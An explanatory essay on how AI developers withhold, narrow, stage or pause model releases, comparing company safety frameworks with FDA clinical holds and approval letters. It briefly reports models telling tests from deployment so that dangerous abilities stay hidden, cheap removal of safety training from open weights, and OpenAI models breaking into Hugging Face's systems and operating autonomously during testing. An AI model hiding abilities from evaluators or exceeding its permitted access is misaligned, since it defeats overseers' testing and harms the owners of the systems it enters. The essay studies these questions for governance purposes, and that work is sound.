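# How institutions withhold, narrow or delay the release of AI capabilities

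## The path from training to release, and the decisions that can stop it

A company that has trained an AI model can keep it for its own staff, sell a version with some abilities blocked, give a few customers access before the rest, or delay its release. A regulator or government can sometimes force one of these choices. Such decisions drew wide debate in 2019, when the American company OpenAI released its text generator GPT-2 in four sizes, smallest first, over nine months. By 2026, several leading developers were restricting or postponing the release of their most capable models.

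The general-purpose models discussed here learn patterns from very large amounts of data and can then do many kinds of task, such as writing text or computer code. Training produces a large file of numbers called weights, which determine how the model turns an input into an output. Anyone who has the weights and enough computing power can run the model, so much of the argument over release is about who gets to hold the weights and who may only send requests to a computer that holds them.

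### From training to general release

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment of the state of the science by more than 100 independent experts, divides AI development into six stages: collecting data, pretraining, further training, assembling a usable system, deploying it, and monitoring and updating it. Deployment starts with use inside the company, then moves to early outside access and general release.

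In pretraining, the developer feeds the model billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound. The run takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Before it starts, the developer can still change almost anything, including what to keep the model from learning. Filtering harmful material out of the training data can work ten times better against later tampering than defences added afterwards, though it may also remove some useful abilities. Once the run is over, changing the data means paying for another run, and developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

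Further training, called post-training, prepares the model for use. Developers show the model worked examples, reward good answers, penalise bad ones, and alternate between training and testing until they are satisfied with the results. Errors are easier to undo at this stage because developers can return to an earlier saved copy, called a checkpoint, and train again from there. They then connect the model to other software, such as a chat window, web access, tools for acting on a computer, and filters that block harmful inputs or outputs. Developers can replace any of these parts without changing the model's weights.

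Internal deployment begins when the developer's own staff and systems start using the model, which may happen before outside release or without one. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it to the public, according to *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025), and some models may never leave the company that built them. The developer can switch off internal access at any time, but this doesn't undo what the model has already done, which may include writing code, running experiments and helping to train a successor. For this reason, *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) places internal use upstream of outside release, since choices that no outsider can examine shape which products will exist later, and when. There is little evidence on the scale of internal use. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) reports a significant information gap, and *What Should Frontier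 AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) found that there was still no standard procedure for reporting on internal use.

Evaluation, meaning tests for dangerous abilities and bad behaviour, overlaps with all of this and leads up to a release candidate. A release candidate is a specific version of the model proposed for release together with its safeguards, which are measures that limit harmful use or behaviour, such as filters, monitoring or identity checks. The developer can still drop the candidate, retrain the model or add a filter, but any change to the model or its safeguards creates a new candidate, for which the old test results may not hold. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) reports that outside evaluators have mostly tested checkpoints through an API, an interface that lets one program send requests to another, without access to the developer's live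 internal systems. The tests are also imperfect predictors of behaviour in ordinary use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that models now more often distinguish a test from real deployment, which could hide a dangerous ability until after release.

During early outside access, a small group of testers, researchers or customers uses the candidate model and may find faults before general release. General release makes the model available to the public or to any paying customer. A developer that keeps the model on its own servers can partly reverse either step by switching the model off, but users keep the text and code they have already obtained.

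Real projects are less orderly than this sequence. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* keeps the conventional stages but cautions that agents, systems that plan and carry out many steps with little supervision, blur the boundaries between them. A developer can also stop at several stages at once. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was doing this in late November 2026. It had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, delayed the full internal deployment of a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time), and paused the general release of new frontier models. It also adopted a 14-day wait before using any new frontier model to improve future ones. Anthropic kept selling its existing models, and Scripps News' *Anthropic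 is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* noted that it had continued to update its top models in recent months.

### Why a developer can withdraw a hosted model but not published weights

A hosted model runs on computers that its developer controls. Users send requests and receive answers, but they don't receive the model's weights. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, list what the developer can do under this arrangement: monitor use, limit the rate of requests, detect anomalies, cut off an account, update safeguards, investigate abuse and retire the model. These controls all depend on every request passing through the developer's computers.

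Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone who downloads them can run the model on their own hardware, alter it and pass it on without the developer's knowledge. A site such as GitHub or Hugging Face, where people share software and models, can delete its copy. That will stop many casual users, but a determined user can look for a copy elsewhere. The developer can publish a corrected version but cannot make anyone install it.

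Anyone who has the weights can also remove the safeguards. Toh and Jain cite an experiment in which researchers undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, a Meta model with published weights, using less than $200 of computing. Passing a safety test is therefore little evidence that altered copies of a model are safe. Before OpenAI published the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025, it trained versions of them for harmful purposes, as an attacker might, and reported that these stayed below its threshold for high capability. This is the right kind of test before an irreversible release, though it can cover only the attacks that the testers thought to try.

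*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) argues that because nobody can undo such a release, everything that happens before it matters more. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) concludes that a developer that cannot release a model safely must not release it at all, and should use concrete, testable criteria to decide whether it can.

There are also serious arguments for publishing weights. Published weights let groups with little money adapt a model to neglected languages, let organisations keep sensitive data on their own machines, and let outside researchers look for faults. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that restricting access may undermine the safety it is meant to protect, and treats tests and staged deployment as only an initial filter against the most foreseeable harms. Withholding one model also delays access to similar capabilities for only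 a limited time. Epoch AI, a research institute, has estimated that the best open-weight models are six months to a year behind the best closed ones.

A developer can't be sure of fully recalling a hosted model either. Thieves could copy the weights, although the *International AI Safety Report 2026* identified no confirmed public case up to December 2025. A competitor can also train its own model on a hosted model's answers, a technique called distillation, and keep the imitation after the original goes offline.

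### Degrees of release

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) describes six levels of release: fully closed; gradual or staged; hosted, where people use the model through a website or application; API access, where they can build it into their own software; downloadable; and fully open, with training data and code as well as weights. More open release makes outside auditing easier but misuse harder to control. Staged release differs from the other five levels because it describes a timetable rather than a form of access. A developer can stage any of the others, and the timetable can fail. Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion only as a hosted model and planned to publish the weights later, but they leaked after 12 days.

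Even an open licence does little for people who lack the data, computing power and expertise to run a system. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (Stinckwich, Wong and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about poorer countries in particular.

*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) provides the reasoning behind the middle of the gradient. A model is both information that people can copy and a tool that they can use. A developer can keep the file and let people use the model only in certain ways. Releasing part of the information does not achieve this, because no amount of it permits the good uses and rules out the bad ones. Researchers at Microsoft ran into this problem with DialoGPT, a chatbot whose output was often offensive. They published the model without the last piece of code it needed to produce text. Users could do nothing with the model until they found substitute code online, and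 then they could use it without restriction.

Structured access needs two sets of controls. Use controls determine who may use the model and for what. The developer can build them into the software or into the procedure for admitting users, for instance by vetting customers. Controls on modification and reproduction stop users from altering or rebuilding the model to escape the use controls. GPT-2's release was not structured access by this standard, since people who downloaded the smaller versions could modify them freely. OpenAI released its successor, GPT-3, through structured access by keeping the model on its own servers and approving the users.

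The objection Shevlane takes most seriously is that structured access lets a company decide who gets a powerful technology, often when it has a commercial interest in the decision. He replies that publishing a model gives users individual freedom but no say in the common rules, and that governments or independent bodies could set the terms of access. Structured access can therefore coexist with outside control, but someone has to provide that control. Toh and Jain would give this role to regulating bodies.

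### Five decisions about one model

Suppose a company has built a model called Heron, which writes software well. Two weeks before general release, testers find that it can also break into the kind of computer network hospitals use. The company has five options.

A *refusal* is a company's recorded decision not to release a candidate to customers. A refusal of Heron applies only to that version with those safeguards. If the engineers retrain it, they have a new candidate and must request another decision.

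A *hold* suspends release or use until stated conditions are met. For example, a company might stop the launch of its model Heron until a filter blocks 99 of every 100 break-in requests in a fixed test. The hold ends when Heron passes. If the company named no condition, its customers would know that Heron was late but not what would end the delay.

A *quarantine* is a hold that also stops ordinary use of the model. The company's programmers, who had been using Heron for months, lose access to it. The weights move to separate machines, where a named team may run the model only to study the break-ins and build the filter.

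*Narrowing* means releasing the model with some capabilities removed, blocked or reserved for approved users. Heron launches on the planned day, but a separate program called a classifier checks requests and answers, and blocks help with hacking for everyone except approved security firms.

*Staged admission* extends access from a small group to larger ones, and each step depends on evidence from the one before. Forty makers of hospital software get Heron first, so they can repair their own products. If a month of their use reveals no serious problems, a thousand vetted companies get access next, and the public later. Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview in 2026 is one such decision.

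Narrowing and staged admission can look alike on launch day, when a few users have more access than the rest. But staged admission commits the company to a plan for widening access, with a test for each step, whereas a narrowed Heron may stay narrowed for good. The company can also combine these decisions. It could quarantine Heron for three weeks, then admit the hospital suppliers, then launch a narrowed version for everybody, and refuse throughout to publish the weights.

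Technical writing also uses "refusal" for a model turning down a user's request, but "declining" is a clearer word for that. If a customer asks Heron for a break-in program and Heron says it cannot help, it has declined, though a cleverly reworded request may still succeed. If the company's managers decide that no customer may use Heron, they have refused to release it, and customers cannot gain access by rewording a request. Before deciding, the managers would want to know, among other things, how reliably Heron declines.

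Heron's managers write their conditions down where others can read them, but outsiders usually have less to go on. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a Tech Trenches commentary on Anthropic's six-week delay, pointed out that nobody outside the company had seen the original November date or would see the day pretraining began, and that Anthropic alone would judge when the work was ready. It still accepted that something in the schedule had changed, because the company had also disclosed a delay in its share prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), writes that control of a model depends in part on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold it back.

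Under established risk management frameworks, an organisation sets its criteria for acceptable risk before it analyses the risk. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) finds that emerging safety practices for frontier AI often depart from such frameworks. How could a decision not to release a model follow a procedure that other people can predict and check?

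## What a build-test-release process does when a model fails

Software companies have a release procedure that their staff can predict and check. An engineer whose program fails a test knows what to do next, who must approve it and how to try again. AI developers have adopted much of this procedure, although engineers designed it for faults they could repair.

### From build to rollback

The process begins with a build, in which engineers turn the current source code into a numbered version that can run. A server then runs automated tests on it. Some tests check one small part, others check that the parts work together, and others check whether old faults have come back.

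A version that passes the tests reaches a release gate, a list of conditions it must meet before customers receive it. Software enforces some of these conditions, for instance by blocking any version with a failed test. Staff responsible for security, privacy, law and reliability judge the rest at a launch review, where they go through a checklist with the team. They ask whether there are enough servers, who will answer an alarm at night, and how the team would undo the release.

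The company then rolls the version out gradually. One user in a hundred may get it first, then one in ten, then everybody, while engineers compare its errors and speed with those of the old version. If the new version does worse, they roll back, returning users to the old version, often within minutes.

When a version fails a release gate, the team usually fixes the fault and submits a new build. If it suspects the test rather than the program, it may run the test again. It can also ask a manager for a waiver, which lets the version through despite the fault, normally with a written reason and a date for the repair. In each case the team still intends to release, whether the delay is an hour or a month. Companies sometimes shelve a model, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, but an ordinary release gate includes no procedure for doing so.

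This process suits ordinary software. A crash usually comes from particular lines of code, and once an engineer has corrected them, the same test can confirm the repair. Heron, the imaginary model that can break into hospital networks, has no such lines to correct. It breaks in with the same skill that customers want for writing software. Retraining may teach Heron to decline the testers' requests without removing that skill, so it can pass the next test although little has changed.

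A developer that misses a requirement may also loosen it. Anthropic's safety framework is a published policy that links dangerous capabilities to required safeguards and decisions. In the policy's public history (Anthropic, 2026), the company disclosed in October 2024 that it had finished a round of evaluations three days after a three-month deadline. Some of the evaluations had also lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. Anthropic judged the risk minimal and extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed testing. The extension was a reasonable response to a three-day delay, but outsiders had no say in judging whether it was reasonable.

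### How retesting can let an unsafe model through

Every test sometimes passes a model it should fail. Suppose Heron's filter must block at least 99 of 100 break-in requests that testers draw at random. A filter that blocks only 95% of such requests in ordinary use would still have about a 4% chance of passing.

Suppose a company tests unsafe candidates one at a time and releases the first that passes. If each has a 5% chance of passing, independent of the others, the chance that at least one of ten passes and is released is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. With three candidates the chance is 14%, and with fourteen it is just over half.

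Successive candidates are rarely independent, because each is usually a revision of the one before, so 40% is usually too high an estimate. If all ten were so alike that they always passed or failed together, the chance would stay at 5%. If they fell into two groups of near-identical models, it would be about 10%.

Revision can also make the estimate far too low. Engineers who see which requests got past the filter will deal with those first, so the next candidate may pass without being any safer. If the chance of passing rose by five percentage points with each attempt, from 5% for the first candidate to 50% for the tenth, the chance that at least one of the ten would pass would be 97%.

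Fresh tests, with requests that the engineers have never seen, stop them from fitting the model to the test. They don't stop luck from accumulating, since ten independent attempts at 5% each still come to 40%. The company can reduce that figure in several ways:

- It can require two independent tests. An unsafe candidate then gets through 0.25% of the time, and the chance of a pass among ten falls to about 2.5%. Safe models suffer too: one that passes each test 90% of the time passes both only 81% of the time.
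- It can limit the number of attempts. A limit of three holds the chance to 14%, but the company must then decide what happens after the third failure, which an ordinary release gate leaves open.
- It can make the test stricter. To keep the total chance at 5% over ten attempts, the test may pass an unsafe candidate only about once in 200 times.

The probability that a released model is unsafe differs from the 40%, because it also depends on how many of the candidates were safe. Suppose that 90 of every 100 candidates are unsafe, and that safe ones pass 95% of the time and unsafe ones 5%. About 14 of the 100 will pass, and roughly a third of those will be unsafe. If only half of the candidates are unsafe, that share falls to 5%. A reviewer who sees one clean result therefore needs to know how many failures came before it.

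All of this assumes that someone can estimate how often the test errs. Anthropic reported in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview that the model had reached the top of the scale on many of the company's most concrete tests of dangerous ability. Such tests can no longer show that a model falls below a threshold, so Anthropic relied more on trends in performance, which it called highly noisy, and on reports from staff who had used the model, which it called inherently subjective. Nobody can estimate an error rate, such as 5%, for judgements based on that kind of evidence.

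### What developers have promised if safeguards fall short

Most safety frameworks require developers to have certain safeguards in place if a model crosses a capability threshold. A release gate also needs a rule for what happens when a model has crossed the threshold and the safeguards aren't good enough.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two thresholds, High and Critical, in each of three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. In cybersecurity, a model is High if it can, for example, automate an entire attack on a reasonably well-defended target. It is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help. OpenAI promises not to deploy a High model until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risk of severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions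 of dollars of damage. It must halt development of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

Both rules create holds, but the conditions for ending them are loose. OpenAI gives no number for "sufficiently minimized", and it left the Critical standard to be written later, so the company would write the standard for ending its own halt. It may also adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable protection, provided overall risk does not rise, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*.

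In early 2026, GPT-5.3-Codex became the first OpenAI model rated High for cybersecurity risk. Safety experts claimed that the company had not applied the required safeguards against misalignment, a model's pursuit of aims that its developers did not intend. According to Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026), OpenAI replied that these safeguards apply only when high cyber risk occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods, and that the model had not demonstrated this autonomy.

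The framework's table lists protection against misalignment for large-scale internal deployment among the safeguards for High cybersecurity, with no mention of autonomy, which supports the critics. But the neighbouring column, which describes the risk, includes the words "in conjunction with", which supports OpenAI. So two people could apply this rule in good faith and reach opposite decisions about the same model.

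The dispute resumed in July 2026, after OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face's systems during testing. Fortune noted that the models had reportedly operated on their own for days, which would seem to meet the autonomy condition. On 18 August, OpenAI disclosed that its next system, Astra, might have reached the Critical threshold in cybersecurity. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was rewriting the Preparedness Framework.

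OpenAI had also paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks and put its largest training run on hold until 28 August. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* adds that OpenAI made closer monitoring mandatory for its most capable runs, which required roughly 20% more computing. OpenAI was rewriting its rules just as it faced its first possible Critical model, and the old rules gave outsiders little basis for predicting when work would resume.

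*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) found a clear commitment by Meta to stop development if safeguards fail. The commitment covers only models that would "uniquely enable" one of the company's threat scenarios, so Meta might not have to stop if a rival's model already made the same attack possible. Google DeepMind uses more discretionary language, listing safeguards that it "may include" once a model passes one of its misuse thresholds, called Critical Capability Levels.

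### How the frameworks scored on release decisions

In a study at the research organisation SaferAI, Stelling and colleagues scored the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria. They took the criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and sorted them into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the process. One researcher first scored three of the groups and another scored the fourth, then two more reviewed all the scores. Firm commitments, such as "we will", scored higher than tentative ones, such as "we may consider".

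The overall scores ran from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted the best practice found anywhere among the twelve would have scored 54%. For the four developers discussed here, Stelling and colleagues gave these marks:

| Company | Overall | Procedure for go/no-go decisions | Commitment to halt if safeguards fall short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 75% | 50% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 75% | 50% |
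| Meta | 21% | 75% | 50% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | at least 50% | 25% or less |

The companies scored higher for describing how they decide than for committing to halt, where none scored above 50%. xAI was the fourth company to reach 50%, and it promised only that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system". OpenAI lost marks because it did not address withdrawing a model already in use.

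No company scored above 10% for setting measurable thresholds for deployment safeguards, such as a limit on how often users can bypass them. Without a fixed threshold, nobody can work out how often an unsafe model would pass when retested.

These are marks for written promises, and companies may do more or less than they promise. For instance, xAI had committed to sharing evaluation results but released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers usually share them. The criteria also reward a company for having a threshold even if the threshold is too high to catch a dangerous model. SaferAI had helped write the framework of G42, which came third. A company may also have legal reasons to avoid firm promises, because a California law allows fines of up to $1 million each time a developer violates its own framework.

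### Anthropic's rewrite of February 2026

Anthropic's marks were for version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which required stricter sets of safeguards, called AI Safety Levels, for more capable models. Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put the required safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. Version 3, in force since 24 February 2026, dropped this commitment, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance. GovAI also points out that Anthropic did not lower any of its existing safeguards.

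Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for the change. The thresholds had proved far more ambiguous than it expected. Its models now passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing them did not show that the risk was high. It had supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. Governments had also moved slowly, and American politics had shifted towards competitiveness and growth.

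Some of the safeguards for later levels might also be impossible for one company to build. Anthropic cited a report in which RAND, a research institute, called security against the most capable state attackers "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined the higher levels to be easy to meet, but it thought this would undermine the spirit of the policy.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) adds an argument about competition. If one developer pauses while the others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the one that paused loses its ability to do safety research. Anthropic concedes that this situation has not yet arisen. The argument supports making a pause conditional on what rivals do, and some of the policy's commitments are conditional in this way, but such commitments restrain nobody until rivals make them too.

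The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what others do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It also requires Risk Reports every three to six months and a Frontier Safety Roadmap of nonbinding public goals. When its safeguards fall short of its recommendations to the industry, Anthropic must describe the gap in a Risk Report, but it doesn't have to stop. An April 2026 update clarified that Anthropic can still pause when it sees fit, even if the policy doesn't require it to.

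Critics replied that people had relied on the old promise. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) reported that many outsiders believed Anthropic had broken its commitments, and that some now gave no weight to any developer's safety promises. In a second post, he called the new version "a plan of action, not a set of commitments". Anthropic can change the text at any time, so readers have to trust the company. Mowshowitz also noted that the recommendations to the industry describe what Anthropic believes safety requires, so by its own account anything less would be insufficient.

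People disagree about whether the old promise was ever unconditional. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a forum post defending the change, an Anthropic employee wrote that the company had always been able to revise the policy, and that it had said it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. The writer accepted that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had committed to pausing alone. A commenter on the post replied that Anthropic employees had never described the commitment as conditional on other companies, and that the text read as unconditional.

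The older wording gives each side some support. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes Anthropic's statement that its system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if safety measures fall behind, with no mention of competitors. But Stelling and colleagues found that by 2025 the promise had an exception. Under a clause in version 2.2, Anthropic might lower its required safeguards if another developer had reached the same dangerous capability without them. Version 3 went much further by removing the duty to pause even if no rival had reached the capability first.

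Anthropic had dropped a smaller promise before. In 2023, it promised to define its fourth safety level by the time it reached the third. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that Anthropic had not fully defined the fourth level when it released Claude Opus 4 with third-level protections in May 2025. A spokesperson called the 2023 text "outdated" and pointed to an October 2024 revision. Anthropic later added that it had defined the capability thresholds for the fourth level, but Obsolete noted that the detailed warning-sign tests Anthropic had originally promised were still missing.

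The first major release decision under version 3 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy came in April 2026, when the company withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release, largely because the model could find and exploit software flaws. Anthropic explained in a footnote to the system card that the decision did not stem from the policy's requirements. The assessment under the policy had covered chemical and biological weapons, misaligned models and automated research, and had concluded that catastrophic risks remained low. An outsider applying the policy to those findings would have had no reason to expect Anthropic to withhold the model.

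## How drug regulators refuse, suspend and limit approval

Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview for reasons that were not in its own policy, and it needed nobody's permission to withhold the model or to reverse that decision. Drug companies work under much tighter rules. In the United States, a company may not test a new drug in people until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has had a chance to object, and it may not sell the drug until the FDA approves it. Federal regulations state the grounds on which the FDA can object at each stage, how long it has to respond and what the company can do next.

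### The 30-day wait and the clinical hold

A company that has tested a drug only on animals must send the FDA an investigational new drug application before testing it on people. The application covers the drug's composition and manufacture, the animal results, the doctors who will run the trial and the plan for treating volunteers. Under the Electronic Code of Federal Regulations, the application takes effect after 30 days unless the FDA orders a clinical hold. The trial can then begin without a reply from the FDA, provided that an ethics board has approved it.

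A clinical hold is an FDA order to delay a proposed trial or suspend one under way. While it lasts, no new patients may receive the drug, and those already taking it normally stop unless the FDA lets them continue for their own safety. The order may cover one trial of the drug or all of them. *Submitting and Reviewing Complete Responses to Clinical Holds* (FDA, 2000) distinguishes complete holds from partial ones.

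The FDA can put a first trial on hold if volunteers would face an unreasonable and significant risk, if the doctors running it are unqualified, or if the information given to those doctors is misleading or incomplete. It can also do this if the company has not supplied enough information to judge the risk, so it doesn't have to show that the drug is dangerous. In later trials, it can also impose a hold if the design clearly cannot answer the trial's question. FDA's *IND Application Procedures* lists typical reasons for a hold, such as an impurity that might be harmful, or a plan to dose every volunteer at once when the drug could cause a sudden, unpredictable reaction.

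The director of the FDA division reviewing the drug usually decides whether to put a trial on hold. Unless patients are in immediate and serious danger, staff first try to settle the problem with the company. The director can impose a hold by telephone but must explain it in writing within 30 days. Once the company has answered every point, the FDA has 30 days to lift or keep the hold and give its reasons. If the agency misses that deadline, the trial stays on hold, although a new trial can start without a response from the FDA.

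A company that disagrees with a hold can ask the FDA to reconsider. If all the company's trials stay on hold for a year, the FDA may make the application inactive, and after five inactive years it may propose termination, which would end the trials. Before terminating an application, the FDA must normally notify the company, give it 30 days to reply and offer a hearing. If a trial poses an immediate and substantial danger, the FDA must terminate the application without waiting for a reply or hearing, but it can reinstate the application if the company removes the danger.

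### Three phases of trials

Phase 1 mainly tests safety and dose, usually in 20 to 80 people. Phase 2 involves up to several hundred patients with the disease and tests whether the drug works. Phase 3 extends this testing to several hundred or several thousand patients. Before each new trial, the company sends the FDA a plan and obtains the ethics board's approval. It may then begin without a new licence unless the FDA intervenes. Within seven days, it must report any unexpected death or life-threatening reaction that the drug may have caused.

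The FDA requires more detailed plans as trials involve more people. A Phase 1 plan can be little more than an outline, except for the parts critical to safety. In a Phase 3 plan, the company must state what it will measure, in whom, and how it will analyse the results. The company normally compares the drug with a placebo or an existing treatment, and assigns patients at random so that the groups are alike. Without a comparison, it could not tell whether the drug had helped patients or they would have recovered anyway.

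### Refusal to file and the complete response letter

After Phase 3, the company applies for permission to sell the pill. eCFR's *FDA Action on Applications and Abbreviated Applications* gives the FDA 60 days to decide whether the application is complete enough to review. The agency can refuse to file one that lacks, for instance, required data or an English translation, but it must give the reason in writing. The company then has 30 days to request an informal meeting. If the two sides still disagree, the company can usually insist that the FDA file the application "over protest" and review it as it stands. This stops the agency from using paperwork to avoid a decision, but it may still refuse approval after the review.

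The regulation gives the FDA 180 days to review an application. Under agreements tied to the fees that companies pay, the agency usually aims to finish reviewing a new drug within ten months of filing, or six months for a priority drug. If it misses the date, the drug is not automatically approved. The agency may consult an advisory committee of outside experts, but it doesn't have to follow their vote.

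When the FDA will not approve an application in its present form, it sends a complete response letter. The letter must describe every specific deficiency the agency has found and, when possible, recommend how to fix them. If the data are plainly inadequate, the FDA may send the letter before inspecting the factory or reviewing the label, so it may find more deficiencies later. *Applications for Approval to Market a New Drug*, a 2008 rule in the Federal Register, replaced the earlier "approvable" and "not approvable" letters with this single form.

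The company has three options:

- It can correct the deficiencies and resubmit, which starts a new review of two or six months, depending on the size of the changes.
- It can withdraw the application and remain free to submit another.
- It can request a hearing. The FDA then has 60 days to approve the drug or formally refuse it and offer the hearing, unless the two sides agree on another period.

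If the company does nothing for a year, the FDA may treat the application as withdrawn after warning the company and giving it 30 days to respond. The FDA must grant any reasonable request for more time.

Summit Therapeutics received one of these letters on 13 November 2026 for ivonescimab, a lung cancer drug. In its main trial, patients given the drug with chemotherapy lived for a median of 16.8 months, against 14 months for those given a placebo with chemotherapy, but the difference missed the trial's threshold for statistical significance. The drug did delay the cancer's progression, but BioSpace's *Summit’s ivonescimab optimism meets FDA scrutiny* reports that the FDA called the delay modest given the side effects and could not tell whether it applied to American patients, because 257 of the 275 recorded cases of progression or death were among patients enrolled in China. The agency had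 raised the enrolment problem in March 2023 and May 2025, before Summit applied. It recommended a new trial across several regions.

That remedy could take years, but other refusals have little to do with whether the drug works. The FDA has refused a liver cancer treatment combining rivoceranib and camrelizumab three times, in 2024, 2025 and 2026. *Back To The Drawing Board* (dpa-AFX, 2026) reports that the third letter cited faults at a manufacturing site, though the agency still considered the trial results strong. Because the FDA gives detailed reasons instead of only rejecting the drug, Summit knows to run another trial and the liver drug's makers know to fix a factory.

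### What the published letters reveal

For most of its history, the FDA kept its letters refusing drug approval confidential and left companies to describe the refusals. Life Science Leader's *An Incomplete Response* cites a 2015 study in which FDA researchers compared 61 letters with the companies' press releases. The releases mentioned 93 of the 687 reasons the agency had given, about 14%.

In July 2025, the FDA put more than 200 complete response letters in a public database. Eglovitch (2025) reported in *FDA publishes 200 complete response letters in transparency effort* that all of them concerned products the agency later approved. The FDA added 89 more that September. According to Wicks and Butler's *Radical Transparency, Act II* (2025), these were the first for applications still pending or withdrawn by companies. A vendor's guide, IntuitionLabs' *FDA Complete Response Letter Database*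 (2026), counted 458 letters by September 2026.

These letters can't show how often the FDA refuses drugs or how many refused drugs it later approves. The first batch covered only drugs that were later approved, and applications approved at the first attempt, which are needed to calculate a refusal rate, generated no letter. FDA researchers with access to the full files produced a better, though older, estimate. Sacks and colleagues (2014), in *Scientific and Regulatory Reasons for Delay and Denial of FDA Approval*, followed 302 applications for new drugs submitted between 2000 and 2012. The FDA approved 151 at the first attempt. Of the other 151, it later approved 71, or 47%, after a median delay of 435 days.

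The FDA has struggled to keep publishing its rejection letters. It had promised to release new ones promptly, but paused in April 2026 after a law firm, acting for an unnamed drug company, asked for more say over what the agency redacts. It posted 14 more in July, days after confirming the pause (Fierce Biotech, *FDA releases 14 new drug rejection letters*, 2026). In November, Liu (2026) reported another apparent pause (*FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures*), and the agency posted Summit's letter within days. Part of the difficulty is staffing. Scott Gottlieb, a former FDA commissioner, said he had decided against publication because removing trade secrets would take too many staff. Hobbs (2026), in *Watchdog Wednesday*, advised companies to assume that investors will soon compare every press release with the letter it describes.

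### Approval with conditions, and access without approval

The FDA can also approve a drug before the usual evidence is available. Under accelerated approval, introduced in 1992 during the AIDS epidemic, it can approve a drug for a serious disease based on the drug's effect on a substitute measure, such as tumour shrinkage, if that effect is reasonably likely to predict a real benefit. The company must then run a further trial to confirm the benefit, and the FDA can withdraw approval if the trial fails to do so.

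Provisional approval depends on the regulator's power to end it, but withdrawal can be slow, and once a drug is in use, patients, doctors and the manufacturer have reasons to resist. In 2011, the FDA gave accelerated approval to Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature birth. The confirming trial failed in 2019, but the manufacturer contested the agency's proposal to withdraw the drug, which stayed on sale until April 2023. A 2022 change in the law allows the FDA to require that the confirming trial be under way before it grants accelerated approval, and to withdraw approval through a faster procedure.

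If a drug is useful but has a serious risk that a warning label cannot control, the FDA can require a risk evaluation and mitigation strategy. The strictest kind restricts distribution. Thalidomide, which caused severe birth defects around 1960, now treats a blood cancer and a complication of leprosy. Only certified doctors may prescribe it and only certified pharmacies may dispense it. Patients must enrol, and women who could become pregnant must use contraception and take regular pregnancy tests. These rules reduce the risk by controlling who receives the drug and checking them repeatedly, without changing the drug itself.

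Expanded access lets some patients take an unapproved drug outside a trial. The patient must have a serious disease and no satisfactory alternative, the likely benefit must justify the risk, and the treatment must not interfere with the trials that could lead to approval. The FDA can put this access on hold if the conditions no longer apply. It cannot make the company supply the drug, even to a patient who has the agency's permission to take it.

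### The cost of saying no

American drug law requires so much evidence because of thalidomide. When a company applied to sell it as a sedative in 1960, companies had to prove that a drug was safe but not that it was effective, and an application took effect after 60 days unless the FDA objected. Frances Kelsey, the FDA medical officer on the case, repeatedly found the safety data inadequate, which held up the application until doctors in Europe linked the drug to birth defects. In 1962, Congress required companies to show that a new drug works and to wait for the FDA's explicit approval.

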